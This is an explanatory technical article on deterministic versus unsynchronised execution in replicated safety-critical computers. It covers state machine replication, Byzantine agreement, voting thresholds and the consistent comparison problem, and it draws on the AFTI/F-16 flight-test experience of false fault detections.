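# Deterministic and asynchronous execution in replicated safety-critical decision systems

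## What is a replicated decision system, and what must its copies share?

A replicated decision system is a group of computers that all work out the same decision, so that the group still delivers a correct one when a member fails. Each member is called a replica or, in avionics, usually a channel. Such systems control aircraft, spacecraft, submarines and jet engines. The Apollo programme's Saturn V rocket flew with a triply redundant computer (Lala and Harper, 1994, *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*). Later, on the Airbus A320, computers had full control with no mechanical backup.

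Designers replicate these systems because a single channel fails too often. In one of Lala and Harper's examples, the probability that an aircraft loses its computer system must be at most one in a billion per hour, while a single channel fails with a probability of one in ten thousand per hour. Several channels together can meet that requirement, but only if the design tolerates a failed channel. Lala and Harper note that extra hardware alone only makes faults more frequent.

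Most designs handle faulty channels by voting, which works only if the healthy channels agree. A designer can arrange this agreement for a conventional program. It is harder to arrange for a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. To see why, we first need to know exactly what the agreement depends on.

### Three computers and a brake pedal

Take a car with no mechanical link between the brake pedal and the brakes. A sensor measures how far the driver has pressed the pedal, from 0 to 100. Three computers, A, B and C, read the sensor every 10 milliseconds, and each computes a brake command on the same scale. To avoid jerks, each computer sets the new command halfway between the previous command and the pedal position. A voter passes on whatever command at least two computers produce.

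The previous command is the computer's state, which is everything a replica stores that can affect its later outputs. Suppose the sensor reads 40 and then 60. Computer A starts from a command of 0, so it computes 20 and then 40. Computer B starts from 8, left over from an earlier test, and computes 24 and then 42. Computer C starts from 0 but receives the two readings in the wrong order, so it computes 30 and then 35. The voter receives 40, 42 and 35 and finds no majority, even though no component has broken.

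State machine replication prevents such accidents. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, described a state machine as a set of possible commands (its inputs), a set of possible states, and a function *e* that takes a command and a state to the next state. In the car, the commands are the pedal readings and *e* is the halving rule. Every computer runs its own copy of the machine and applies the same sequence of commands. If two copies are in the same state and receive the same command, *e* puts both in the same next state. By induction, copies that start in the same state will be in the same state after each command.

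Lamport's scheme did not tolerate faults. Each computer had to hear from all the others before it could proceed, so, as Lamport noted, one failure halted the whole system. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) shows how to add fault tolerance to Lamport's scheme. Schneider sets two requirements: every healthy replica must receive every request (Agreement), and every healthy replica must process the requests in the same relative order (Order). If the healthy replicas also start in the same state and take deterministic steps, they produce the same outputs.

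Without Order, computers can each follow their rule correctly and still produce a wrong result together. In *The Implementation of Reliable Distributed Multiprocess Systems*, Lamport (1978) imagines three computers that take airline bookings and grant a seat whenever two of them approve. Two seats are left, and three requests arrive at about the same time at different sites. Each computer approves the first two requests that reach it. With unlucky timing, each request collects two approvals, and the airline sells three seats when it has only two. A common sequence would have prevented this. Order matters less where requests commute, meaning that either order leads to the same outputs and the same final state. Presses of the pedal commute for a computer that only counts them, but not for one that applies the halving rule.

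A program can lose determinism without containing anything random. Schneider gives an example close to the car, in which a controller repeatedly reads a sensor, computes an adjustment and sends it to an actuator. If a single loop does all of this and the sensor value changes with time, the outputs depend on how fast the loop runs as well as on the requests, so the program is not a state machine. Schneider's solution is to have a separate process sample the sensor and submit the value as a request, so that the state machine only computes. If the designer replicates the sampling process as well, its copies will read their sensors at slightly different moments and submit different values, so the system still needs a way to decide which reading to use.

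Lala and Harper state these requirements in engineering terms for channels whose outputs must match bit for bit. The channels must start in identical states, down to the contents of their caches, registers and counters, and perform identical operations. They must also receive identical inputs, including interrupts (signals that break into a running program), which must reach every channel at the same point in its instruction stream. Finally, the slowest healthy channel must finish a given sequence of instructions within a bounded interval after the fastest, a timing condition that the basic definition of a state machine doesn't include.

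### Decision points

Skew is the time difference between the same step in two replicas. A bound on it lets the designer fix a decision point, the moment in each cycle when the voter compares the replicas' outputs and releases one. Suppose the fastest brake computer needs 3 milliseconds for its calculation and the skew never exceeds 0.5 milliseconds. Every healthy computer will then have delivered its command by 3.5 milliseconds after the fastest one starts its cycle, so a computer whose command is missing at that point is faulty. If the voter compared the outputs at 3.2 milliseconds instead, it might compare a new command from A with the previous cycle's command from B and wrongly classify a healthy computer as faulty.

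The copies need not stay exactly synchronized between decision points. How often these points must occur depends on the machine being controlled. Lala and Harper put the maximum time between correct control inputs at 40 to 100 milliseconds for an aerodynamically unstable fighter and 20 to 50 milliseconds for some advanced jet engines. These deadlines are too short to suspend the application and diagnose the fault, so the voter releases the majority's command immediately and diagnosis can happen later. A real system compares values at several stages, which Lala and Harper call voting planes: when sensor values arrive, between the computers, at the computers' outputs, and at the actuator.

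Whether two commands must be identical to count as agreeing, or only close, is a further choice of design.

### Kinds of fault, and how many copies they demand

A computer with a crash fault stops and does nothing more. Schneider works with fail-stop faults, a convenient kind of crash fault that the other computers can detect. At the other extreme, a component with a Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily, for instance by sending different values to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding a besieged city must agree on a common plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors.

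Schneider considers it enough to assume fail-stop faults for most applications, but he recommends the Byzantine assumption, that a faulty component may behave arbitrarily, for systems on which lives depend. Lala and Harper defend the Byzantine assumption on grounds of cost. If channels fail once in ten thousand hours and the target is one system failure in a billion hours, a designer who works from a list of expected faults has to convince the certifying authority that fewer than one fault in 100,000 will fall outside the list. The designer doesn't need such a list if the system tolerates arbitrary behaviour. By 1973, engineers at the Draper Laboratory, where Lala and Harper both worked, had observed clocks failing arbitrarily.

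If a reliable voter collects the outputs, *t* + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate *t* fail-stop faults, because at least one healthy replica remains and any output a fail-stop computer delivers is correct. Tolerating *t* Byzantine faults requires 2*t* + 1 replicas, so that the healthy ones outnumber the faulty ones. A single Byzantine fault therefore requires three replicas. If there were only two brake computers and they disagreed, the voter could tell that one had failed, but not which.

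The voter may also fail. Schneider proposes replicating it along with the device it drives and combining the devices' outputs physically. For example, several actuators might push on one wing flap so that it moves in the direction most of them push.

All this assumes that the healthy computers received the same reading, which voting on outputs cannot ensure. A faulty sensor can put a marginal voltage on a wire, which one computer reads as a 0 and another as a 1. A healthy sensor can cause the same disagreement if two computers read it while its value is changing. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the computers must exchange the values they received and agree on one, which is harder than voting on outputs.

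Suppose the pedal sensor is wired only to computer A, which passes the reading on to B and C. B receives 40 from A, then checks with C, which reports that A sent it 60. If A is healthy and C is faulty, B must use 40. But A may instead be faulty and have sent B and C different numbers. B sees the same messages in both cases, so it will use 40 in both. By the same reasoning, C will use 60 if it is healthy. So when A is faulty, the two healthy computers continue with different inputs, and no other scheme for exchanging unsigned messages between three computers can prevent this.

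A fourth computer, D, removes the ambiguity. A sends its reading to B, C and D. Each of these three relays the number it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three numbers it holds. If A is faulty and sends 40, 60 and 60, B, C and D all hold the same three numbers and choose 60. If A sends three different numbers, they still agree as long as they use the same rule, such as taking the median. If A works correctly and C is faulty, B holds 40 from A, 40 relayed by D and an arbitrary number from C, so it chooses 40.

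In general, the copies need to number at least 3*f* + 1 to reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine faults. If 3*f* computers were enough, three computers could each simulate *f* of them and together tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Lala and Harper list the further conditions: 2*f* + 1 separate paths between the participants, *f* + 1 rounds of exchange and a bounded skew. Lamport and colleagues prove that approximate agreement requires just as many participants, using the example of generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

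Lala and Harper therefore write that a triple-redundant majority-voting architecture does not meet the requirement. The units to count, though, are those that fail independently, whether or not they are full computers. A pedal sensor with its own electronics and its own line to each of the three computers can serve as A, with the computers as B, C and D, so its reading is safe against a single fault. The arrangement does not protect a value that originates inside one of the three computers.

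Another solution is for A to sign its readings in a form that no other computer can forge, so that B and C can exchange the signed readings they received. Each then holds a 40 and a 60 signed by A, which proves that A is faulty, and both apply the same fixed rule to the pair. Three computers are then enough both to agree on the input and to give a majority at the output. The signature need not be cryptographic if it only has to protect against random malfunctions. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple multiplication code that a broken processor would match by chance about once in *P* attempts, where the designer can make *P* as large as they like.

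### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Avionics engineers call channels asynchronous when they run on separate clocks and so sample and compute at slightly different times. *Unsynchronised channels* is the clearer term, because theorists call a network asynchronous when a message may take any length of time to arrive.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) gives theoretical definitions of synchrony. A synchronous system has a known upper bound Δ on message delivery time and a known upper bound Φ on the relative speeds of its processors. An asynchronous system has no such bounds. In a partially synchronous system, either fixed bounds exist but are not known in advance, or the bounds are known but hold only after some unknown time.

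Three brake computers may each have their own quartz clock and share a data bus that delivers every message within 2 milliseconds. An engineer would correctly call this system asynchronous because the clocks are independent, and a theorist would correctly call it synchronous because message delay is bounded. The labels are reversed when computers with excellent clocks communicate over a congested public network.

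The theorist's distinction decides what a computer can infer from silence. Lamport and colleagues give the rule for a time-out. If a message takes at most μ to produce and deliver, and healthy clocks differ by at most τ, then a message due to start at time *T* must arrive by *T* + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. With a μ of 2 milliseconds and a τ of 1, a computer that has heard nothing 3 milliseconds after the due time can count the sender as faulty. Without a bound on delay no waiting time is long enough, and a dead computer looks just like a slow one. (For the same reason no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network where even one computer may crash.)

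The change also affects the number of copies, as MIT's course notes *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024) show. Three servers store a value, and one of them is faulty. A client stores "A" on all three and then sends "B". The faulty server and one healthy server acknowledge the "B", but the message to the other healthy server is late. The client cannot wait for that server, because it might be the faulty one, so it accepts the two matching replies. When the client later requests the value, the faulty server replies "A", the server that missed the update also replies "A", and the client accepts the outdated value by two votes to one. The voter in the car avoids this error because it can wait for all three computers until the decision point and treat any that has not replied by then as faulty.

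The lecture's remedy is to use 3*f* + 1 servers and require the client to wait for 2*f* + 1 matching replies. Any two groups of that size share at least *f* + 1 members, so at least one healthy server belongs to both, and the client cannot unknowingly accept the stale value. Protocols that also repair the server left behind came later. Liskov dates her MIT group's design for crashes to the 1980s and its extension to Byzantine faults to the late 1990s.

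### Three meanings of "deterministic"

"Deterministic" can mean that a program always gives the same output for the same input, or that several replicas give the same output as one another. Engineers of real-time systems often use it to mean that a computation finishes within a known time. The brake computers can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose each computer applies the halving rule to readings it takes at its own moment. The program is repeatable and punctual, because any one computer given the same recorded readings twice will produce the same commands both times, always within 3.5 milliseconds. But on the road, while the driver's foot is moving, A samples 40 and B samples 41, so the replicas issue different commands.

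Suppose all three copies receive the same readings, but instead of the halving rule they run a routine that refines its answer until further refinement changes almost nothing. Most readings need five rounds, and a few need five hundred. The copies always produce the same bits, but occasionally they finish after the decision point. Voting doesn't protect against this, because all three copies are late together. Lala and Harper hold that a missed deadline can do as much harm as a hardware failure.

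In the last case, the computers agree on a new random number in every cycle and add it to the command. Their commands match and arrive on time, but the same pedal position can give a different command tomorrow. The random number can also be treated as another input, in which case the run would repeat exactly if the number had been recorded. The state machine approach treats it this way, and randomness is harmless as long as every copy receives the same number. If each computer draws its own number, the commands still arrive on time, but they no longer match, and the same pedal position still doesn't give a repeatable command.

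*Bitwise reproducibility* means that a computation repeated on the same input gives exactly the same bits. *Replica determinism* means that healthy replicas, given the same inputs in the same order, produce the same outputs within a known time. A vote on identical outputs needs replica determinism. An engineer can test bitwise reproducibility by running one brake computer twice on the same recording and comparing the results. To test replica determinism, she has to run all three computers on the same inputs and check that their outputs match and arrive on time.

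## Why does voting work best when the copies are in identical states?

When healthy replicas always produce identical outputs, a voter can treat any difference as a sign of a fault. If their outputs may differ, the voter needs a limit on acceptable differences, and a limit wide enough to accept every healthy replica will also let some faults through. Designers therefore try to keep the replicas in identical states, which doesn't happen automatically even when they run the same program on the same type of computer.

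### How healthy copies come apart

Cars make the problem harder because a controller for the engine or anti-lock brakes has to be fast, dependable and cheap. *Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Systems* (Poledna, 1995) used such systems as a benchmark for ways of keeping replicas consistent. *Replica Determinism and Flexible Scheduling in Hard Real-Time Dependable Systems* (Poledna, Burns and colleagues, 2000) attributes the differences between healthy replicas to their contact with the physical world and to how each computer runs internally.

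A system that interacts with the physical world needs sensors, and sensors have limited accuracy. Two working thermometers in the same vessel may therefore report 100 °C and 99.99 °C.

Replicas can diverge through scheduling, the choice of which task to run next. Safety-critical software traditionally used a cyclic executive, a fixed table of procedures that run in the same order every time. This approach wastes processor time and works poorly for jobs that arrive irregularly. By 2000, engineers in avionics and car electronics were using or evaluating schedulers that choose tasks by priority while the system runs.

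Poledna and colleagues show how such a scheduler can change the order of messages. Processors P and Q both run a routine task and an urgent one, and each task sends a message when it finishes. P also runs an extra task, which the designer hasn't replicated because it isn't critical. No task can interrupt another. When the routine task becomes ready, Q is idle and starts it at once, but P is busy with its extra task. The urgent task becomes ready before P finishes the extra one, so P runs the urgent task next and then the routine task. Q has already started the routine task, so it runs the urgent one second. The two processors therefore send the same messages in opposite orders.

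Giving both processors the same tasks doesn't fix this if an urgent task can interrupt a routine one, which engineers call preemptive scheduling. Designers typically give each processor its own clock so that one failed clock can't stop them all, but no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. Suppose the urgent task becomes ready just as the routine task is finishing. Q is slightly ahead and has already sent the routine message. P still has a few instructions left when the urgent task interrupts, so P sends the urgent message first.

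Any program that acts on the order of messages can then reach a different conclusion on each processor. In a plant, one processor might call for a shutdown while the other calls for continued operation. In an alarm system, the processors might attribute the same alarm to different causes. Poledna and colleagues point out that a voter can't settle such a disagreement without extensive knowledge of the application. Their remedy allows the order of execution to vary but makes each message readable only after its sender's deadline, so that all copies of a receiving task read the same version.

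Replicas that each read their own computer's clock can get different values. If each replica raises an alarm when a valve takes more than 5 seconds to close, one may measure 4.999 seconds and another 5.001, so only the second raises the alarm. Replicas can also diverge when they adapt to their workload, for instance by skipping an optional calculation whenever they are running late.

Replicas can also diverge when they are built with different compilers. ACCU's *Determinism*, an article from a programmers' association, notes that some compilers rearrange floating-point calculations. Two standard libraries can also list entries with equal keys in different orders, even if both follow the language's rules.

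### The consistent comparison problem

Many of these differences start out small enough for a voter to ignore, but they often grow because programs compare numbers with limits and do quite different things depending on which side of a limit a number falls.

Suppose two healthy replicas control the heating of a chemical vessel. The program shuts the fuel valve if the temperature is above 100 degrees and otherwise holds it 60 per cent open. Replica A computes a temperature of 99.9 degrees and replica B computes 100.1, so A commands 60 per cent and B commands 0. A difference of 0.2 degrees has produced commands that differ by more than half the valve's range. A voter that tolerated such a gap would also tolerate most faults. If B also enters a shutdown mode that lasts until an operator resets it, the commands will still differ after the temperature has fallen. Adding a third replica doesn't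 help, because its temperature will also fall on one side of the limit and the voter will then classify a healthy replica as faulty by two votes to one.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) named this problem in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. They identified it in N-version programming, in which several separately written versions of a program run in parallel. When the versions' outputs differ, the voter treats the majority as correct, as Knight and Leveson explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

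Separately written versions can compute slightly different numbers from the same input, because computers store numbers with finite precision. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, one version might add 0.4 to 100 twice, rounding to 100 each time. Another might add the two small numbers first, then add 0.8 to 100 and round to 101. If both then test whether the result is above 100, they take different branches. Brilliant and colleagues show that nobody can guarantee consistent results when versions compare the results of finite-precision calculations. Correct versions can therefore produce completely different outputs, and the system may reach no consensus even though no version has failed.

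Identical copies with identical inputs don't have this problem, because they make the same rounding errors. It arises as soon as their inputs differ, as A's and B's did.

Rounding the temperatures to whole degrees before testing them doesn't make disagreement rarer. It only moves the boundary from 100 to 100.5. Temperatures of 99.9 and 100.1 both become 100, so neither replica shuts the valve. But 100.4 becomes 100 and 100.6 becomes 101, so two replicas with those temperatures disagree. If the temperature rises by 1 degree per second and the replicas are 0.2 degrees apart, they disagree for 0.2 seconds as they cross the boundary, wherever it is.

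No useful rule can guarantee that healthy replicas agree if each replica applies it only to its own reading. Suppose a rule always gave the same answer for any two temperatures 0.2 degrees apart. It would give the same answer at 99.9 and 100.1, at 100.1 and 100.3, and so on along the scale. Over 900 such steps, the answer at 19.9 degrees would have to match the answer at 199.9, so the rule could not distinguish a cold vessel from a dangerously hot one. A useful rule therefore has to change its answer somewhere, and the readings of two healthy replicas can fall on either side of that point.

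Using separate limits for closing and reopening the valve can prolong the disagreement. Suppose the valve closes above 100 degrees and reopens below 95, and the temperature peaks at a value that A computes as 99.9 and B as 100.1. B commands the valve to close but A does not, and they disagree until the vessel cools below 95.

The replicas can avoid the problem by exchanging their temperatures and agreeing on one to test, such as the median. This takes at least one round of communication before every such decision. If the versions are written separately, they must also all compute the same intermediate quantity, which limits how much they can differ.

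### The price of a tolerance

Some designers accept small differences between the copies and vote inexactly. Lala and Harper cite the F-16 fighter's flight controls, whose developers struggled to set the voting thresholds, and the Boeing 737's yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swinging.

Inexact voting works well for choosing an output. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA guide, explains why a voter with three replicas can take the middle value. If one replica is faulty, the middle value either comes from a healthy replica or lies between two healthy values, so it is acceptable either way. The voter doesn't need a threshold to choose this value, but it does need one to identify the failed replica.

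Finding the faulty replica matters because another may fail later. Butler imagines four processors that vote on whether to release a parachute. If two are faulty and still vote, the healthy pair may vote for release and the faulty pair against it, and the voter could easily pick the wrong side.

The smallest threshold that never convicts a healthy replica depends on how fast the measured quantity can change. Suppose the replicas measure the angle of an aircraft's control surface, which turns at no more than *R* degrees per second. If two healthy replicas sample it at most *S* seconds apart, the angle can change by at most *R* × *S* between the samples. Let *N* be the largest difference that sensor noise alone can cause between two healthy readings. The threshold *T* must then satisfy

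*T* ≥ *R* × *S* + *N*.

With a maximum rate of 40 degrees per second, a skew of 20 milliseconds and 0.2 degrees of noise, the threshold must be at least 40 × 0.02 + 0.2 = 1.0 degree.

Smaller faults can now go undetected. Suppose one sensor develops a constant error. While the surface is still, the readings otherwise differ only by noise, so an error of up to 0.8 degrees never crosses the threshold. When the surface moves, the effect of the skew may add to the error and reveal it, or cancel part of it. Only an error above 2.0 degrees is certain to show in every comparison, because normal differences between healthy readings can offset up to 1.0 degree of it.

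Reducing the skew to 1 millisecond would lower the threshold to 0.24 degrees. Lowering it to zero would also require the replicas to use the same reading, so that the noise affects all of them alike.

This calculation applies only to a raw reading. A program that multiplies the angle by 3 also multiplies the difference by 3, and a program that tests the angle against a limit can turn a tiny difference into a very large one. Outputs from healthy copies also differ much more in a fast manoeuvre than in level flight, so the right threshold depends on how the aircraft is flying. Lala and Harper conclude that designers have no mathematically precise way to define thresholds for the outputs, and no general way to calculate what share of faults a given threshold will catch. In an evaluation they cite, engineers tested five voting algorithms against six kinds of fault, including stuck values and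 constant drift, and judged none completely adequate.

Inexact voting also requires values that can be meaningfully close to each other. Most messages in a computer network don't describe physical quantities. If one replica selects item 17 from a list and another selects item 18, the numbers are close but the replicas disagree. Lala and Harper therefore expect that designers who choose inexact voting will eventually have to solve the problems of exact voting as well.

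### Differences that outlast their cause

The threshold calculation also ignores memory. Some programs gradually lose their differences. In the car with three brake computers, the halving rule shrank the initial gap of 8 between A and B to 4 and then to 2. An integrator doesn't forget in this way. It adds up the error, meaning the difference between the desired and the measured value, and the controller uses the running total to keep pushing until the error is gone. In each cycle of length Δ*t*, the integrator computes

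new total = old total + error × Δ*t*.

Suppose the errors that two healthy replicas measure differ by 1.0 degree for half a second and then agree again. The totals move apart by 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 degree-seconds. Afterwards both replicas add the same amounts, so the gap stays at 0.5. If the controller commands 2 degrees of movement for each degree-second in the total, the two commands will keep differing by 1.0 degree, which leaves no margin below the threshold even though the readings are now identical.

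A small permanent difference is worse. If B's sensor reads 0.1 degrees higher than A's, which is within the allowance for noise, the totals separate by another 0.1 degree-seconds every second. The commands diverge by 0.2 degrees per second and pass the threshold after 5 seconds. The aircraft's response can't correct both replicas, because when A measures no error, B still measures an error of 0.1 degrees. Designers can limit the drift by having the replicas regularly exchange their totals and adopt a common one, which restores part of a common state.

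Butler describes how a fault in one channel can start a drift between the healthy ones. Three channels measure a value of 177 and send each other their readings. One healthy channel reads 177 and the other 176. The faulty channel reports 207 to one of them and 7 to the other, and uses 107 itself. Each channel then takes the middle of its three numbers. The healthy channel that received 207 chooses 177, while the other two channels choose 176. If the voter requires identical outputs, it will wrongly identify the healthy channel that used 177 as faulty. If the voter takes the middle value, there is no immediate problem, but while the fault persists, the two healthy channels can drift apart until the system removes one for crossing the threshold.

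Exact voting depends on the replicas having agreed on their inputs first. If they have not, it is quicker than approximate voting to treat a healthy channel as faulty.

### What a known common state makes possible

Once the replicas meet the conditions for identical outputs, the voter can detect faults by testing for equality. If two outputs differ in even one bit, there is a fault, and a replica whose output differs from the majority is faulty. This rule is the same whether the system controls an aircraft or a chemical vessel. According to Lala and Harper, application programmers can also write, debug and validate their software as if it were going to run on a single computer.

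Comparing outputs won't reveal a corrupted memory cell until the program uses it. Replicas with a common state can look for such errors earlier by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the contents of memory. Replicas on separate clocks can't do this for their working data, since their memories differ even when nothing is wrong.

A common state also makes tests repeatable. The result of a test on unsynchronised channels may depend on how their clocks line up. Suppose three computers work in cycles of 20 milliseconds and a shift of 1 millisecond can affect the result. Relative to the first computer, each of the other two can start its cycle at any of 20 points, which gives 400 alignments for every test. An engineer who tests one alignment can't assume that the other 399 will behave the same way.

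After an incident, investigators can feed the recorded inputs to a copy of the program and follow it through the same states again. AdvantageKit, a logging tool for robots, offers this kind of replay, but only if all data sources are deterministic and synchronised. Its documentation warns programmers against using raw hardware timestamps and other data that the log does not properly capture, and recommends replaying logs regularly during development to check that the outputs match the real ones. When replicas share a common state, one log of the agreed inputs is enough to reconstruct what every healthy copy did, whereas unsynchronised channels require a record of each channel's own readings and their timing.

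Finally, a replica can rejoin the group after a transient fault, such as an electromagnetic disturbance that corrupts memory but leaves the hardware intact. It restarts and copies the state of the healthy replicas, and from then on its outputs match theirs exactly. The copied state must come from a single point in the sequence of inputs. If copying takes 50 milliseconds and a cycle takes 10, the healthy replicas advance five cycles during the copy, so the returning replica must store the inputs that arrive in that time and process them before it votes. Unsynchronised channels have several similar states instead of a single correct one to copy, and an integrator may preserve any difference between the returning replica's state and the others.

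Simple controllers often recover without this help. Butler points out that they keep relatively little internal state, so new sensor readings replace much of the corrupted memory. State transfer matters more for programs that keep a lot of internal state. It also isn't necessary to determine quickly whether a fault was transient or permanent. Butler reports that in a typical replicated system, even a delay of a few minutes doesn't reduce reliability.

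### Identical and wrong

Replicas can agree and still be wrong. If all three replicas in the chemical plant receive a reading of 90 degrees when the vessel is at 110, they will all issue the command to keep heating it, and the voter will pass it on. Voting also can't detect a programming mistake when the copies are in identical states, because they reach the mistake at the same step and produce the same wrong bits.

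A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several replicas fail together. Besides software bugs, Butler lists processor design errors, compiler errors, manufacturing defects and lightning as possible causes. Lala and Harper consider common-mode failures the main cause of failure in computers that correctly tolerate Byzantine faults. Designers can handle independent hardware faults with a general method, but they need many separate techniques to deal with common causes.

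Separately written programs might not share the same mistake, but they can't be in identical states, so the consistent comparison problem returns. The designers of the Space Shuttle kept voting separate from the protection provided by independently written software. Four computers ran the same software, and their outputs had to match bit for bit. A fifth computer of the same type held independently written software that could bring the vehicle home, and the crew could transfer control to it manually. Because this computer was a backup and didn't vote, its outputs didn't have to match those of the other four.

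## What happened when redundant flight computers ran on separate clocks?

In 1982 and 1983, the US Air Force, NASA and the US Navy flew a research fighter whose three flight control computers ran on separate clocks. On its 44th flight, each computer marked the other two as failed, and the pilot landed with one computer in control. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight control computers about four seconds after touching down in Taipei. In both aircraft, the fault detection had treated a difference between healthy channels as a fault, and investigators traced neither event to a broken computer.

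### A fighter with three unsynchronised computers

The AFTI/F-16 was an F-16 fighter that the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration programme had rebuilt with digital flight controls and two extra control surfaces, called canards, below the engine inlet. The NASA engineer Mackall (1988) describes its design, testing and flights in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*. The computers had full authority over the control surfaces, and the airframe was unstable enough to need some electronic help to fly.

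The aircraft was meant to keep flying after any two failures. Earlier systems needed four computers for this, and three would cost less to buy and maintain. If the last two computers disagree, comparing them can't show which one is faulty, so the designers added self-tests to identify it.

General Dynamics, the contractor, left the computers unsynchronised because its engineers believed that synchronising them would create a single point where lightning or electromagnetic interference could disable the system. The engineers foresaw problems with testing and mismatched data but, according to Mackall (1983) in *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience*, expected them to shrink as the design matured.

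Each computer ran its control program 64 times a second. It read its own sensors, sent the readings to the other two computers, and rejected any reading too far from the others. For most sensors, it averaged the remaining readings. It calculated commands for seven control surfaces from these averages. A monitor compared the three computers' commands for each surface, and if one computer failed this comparison on three or more surfaces, the system rejected the whole computer.

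Because the computers sampled the sensors at different moments, their averages differed slightly. The engineers worried most about the pilot's control stick, which can move faster than the aircraft does. As a worst case, they assumed the pilot went from no command to full command in a tenth of a second, or 1,000 per cent per second. Each computer sampled the sensors four times per cycle, or 256 times a second, so the input could change by 1,000 ÷ 256 = 3.9 per cent between samples. The engineers' analysis put the difference between computers at less than 4 per cent. With one sample per cycle, the input could have changed by 15.6 per cent between samples.

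The control program then enlarged these differences because it multiplied its inputs by large factors, called gains, to make the aircraft respond sharply. During ground tests, the commands of healthy computers differed enough to trip the monitor, especially in the fighter's advanced control modes. Mackall reports that the engineers reduced the gains to stop the false alarms, which changed how the aircraft flew. Mackall later recommended that designers not have to tailor control laws to the redundancy in this way.

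The monitor's threshold was initially 15 per cent of a command's full range. A computer had to exceed it for four cycles, about 62 milliseconds, before the system counted a failure. Healthy computers still exceeded it in fast manoeuvres, so the engineers raised the threshold by the amount the command had changed in the previous cycle. If the command had changed by 5 per cent, the threshold rose to 20 per cent.

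Skew had forced the limit up, as the threshold calculation in the previous section would predict, so real faults smaller than the limit could go undetected. For the horizontal tail, the 15 per cent limit was 3.75 degrees. Mackall calculates that a failure of this size at low altitude and high speed would jolt the aircraft by more than 3 g, well beyond what the specification allowed.

The hydraulic actuators that moved the control surfaces made their own comparison, with limits so tight that skew alone would have tripped them. To prevent this, all three computers normally sent the actuators the command that computer B had calculated. Mackall observes that, within the failure thresholds, the triple system then behaved like a single computer flying the aircraft. An error in B that stayed below the threshold passed directly to the control surfaces.

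### Flight 44

On flights 23 and 28, the system reported a failure in a single computer three times. The programme's engineers knew that random skew might make several computers appear to fail at the same time, and accepted the risk.

On flight 44 the pilot was flying at 170 knots in one of the fighter's special control modes, with the rudder pedals fully pressed. In these modes, part of the program called the rudder fader removes the pedal command below 170 knots to keep the aircraft controllable. Each computer used its own airspeed value, and sensor noise and skew had put these values 3 knots apart.

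Near the fader's limit, a 3-knot difference in airspeed can greatly change how much of the pedal command a computer passes on. For example, three computers with airspeeds of 170, 171.5 and 173 knots might pass on 0, 50 and 100 per cent of the same command. The real fader also passed a different amount in each computer.

Each computer used its result as the starting value of an integrator, so the differences persisted. The three computers' commands to the canards diverged, and the monitors tripped. Each computer marked the other two as failed.

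The designers had provided an independent analogue unit that could fly the aircraft home if the whole digital system failed. It used none of the digital software, and either the pilot or the system itself could engage it. The unit should have engaged automatically on flight 44, but a second design error prevented it from doing so. The redundancy software made no provision for two simultaneous failures, because the designers had ruled them out as impossible. The pilot could not reset the computers, although their hardware was intact. He landed safely with one computer in control.

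The specification did not address false fault detection. It allowed one loss of control through the digital system in ten million flight hours, but the calculation included only hardware failures and assumed that the system would detect them correctly. A system could satisfy this calculation and still discard healthy computers. Mackall recommends that specifications state that false fault detection is unacceptable when it causes the system to lose its redundancy.

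Engineers had tested the control modes on the ground for months and the rudder fader many times, but they never saw the failure because the airspeeds in the three computers never differed by enough. They did not control the skew or the sensor noise, and did not record the exact values in the three computers. A test at 170 knots with full pedal could therefore pass every time without showing what would happen when the airspeeds were 3 knots apart.

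### A vote that controlled nothing

Another false alarm came from a switch in the roll-control software, which chose between two calculation paths based on the size of the stick and pedal commands. When the commands were close to the switching threshold, the computers could choose different paths, and the monitor then reported a hardware failure.

The engineers decided that the three computers should vote on the position of the switch and all use the result. The change passed extensive simulation tests, but the failure indication returned on the first flight that repeated the original manoeuvre. The computers were voting correctly, but because of a coding error, each one still set its switch by its own decision instead of the voted result. The programme banned flight under the conditions that could trigger the error until the next software release.

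The simulation had no sensor noise, so the three computers would usually make the same choice independently, and a test could pass whether or not the vote controlled the switch. Mackall attributes the missed error to the lack of noise and to the random timing of the computers. A useful test would have forced the computers to disagree and then checked that the outvoted computer changed its switch.

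Voting on switches became the usual repair. Engineers corrected at least six of the fifteen in-flight failure indications in Mackall's list this way, including the one for flight 44. But each vote protects only one decision. If the computers still work from different inputs, any other limit in the program can lead them to different decisions, and the engineers found these limits one at a time as alarms occurred in flight.

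### Reliable hardware and frequent alarms

The flight computers had no confirmed hardware failure in 175 hours of flight. The only hardware failure was a pin pushed out of place in an electrical connector. On the ground, the three computers ran for 6,200 hours each and had three failures in total, or one per 6,200 computer-hours. The predicted rate was one per 1,200, so the hardware was about five times as reliable as expected.

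Mackall counts fifteen false failures and one real one over the 118 flights. The 1983 paper attributes the false failures to asynchronous operation, but the list in the later report also includes a poorly designed cockpit switch, an angle-of-attack alarm caused by dissimilar sensors, and several indications that nobody could explain.

On flight 15, the unit that manages the aircraft's weapons malfunctioned and requested a change of control mode 50 times a second. The flight computers changed mode five times a second, which felt to the pilot like rough air. Simulation later showed that if he had been manoeuvring, the differences between modes would have caused the whole digital system to fail. The original fault was outside the flight computers, in a unit with no redundancy for these requests.

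The trouble on flight 36 began with a different mistake. The simulator used to develop the controls had modelled sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side, only up to 10 degrees. In flight, a full rudder input took the fighter past 20 degrees and briefly out of control. The fuselage then blocked the air to one of the pressure probes, and the computers used that probe's faulty readings until the error reached the failure threshold. Each computer used air data to update its gains four times a second, but the computers did this at different times, so their commands began to differ.

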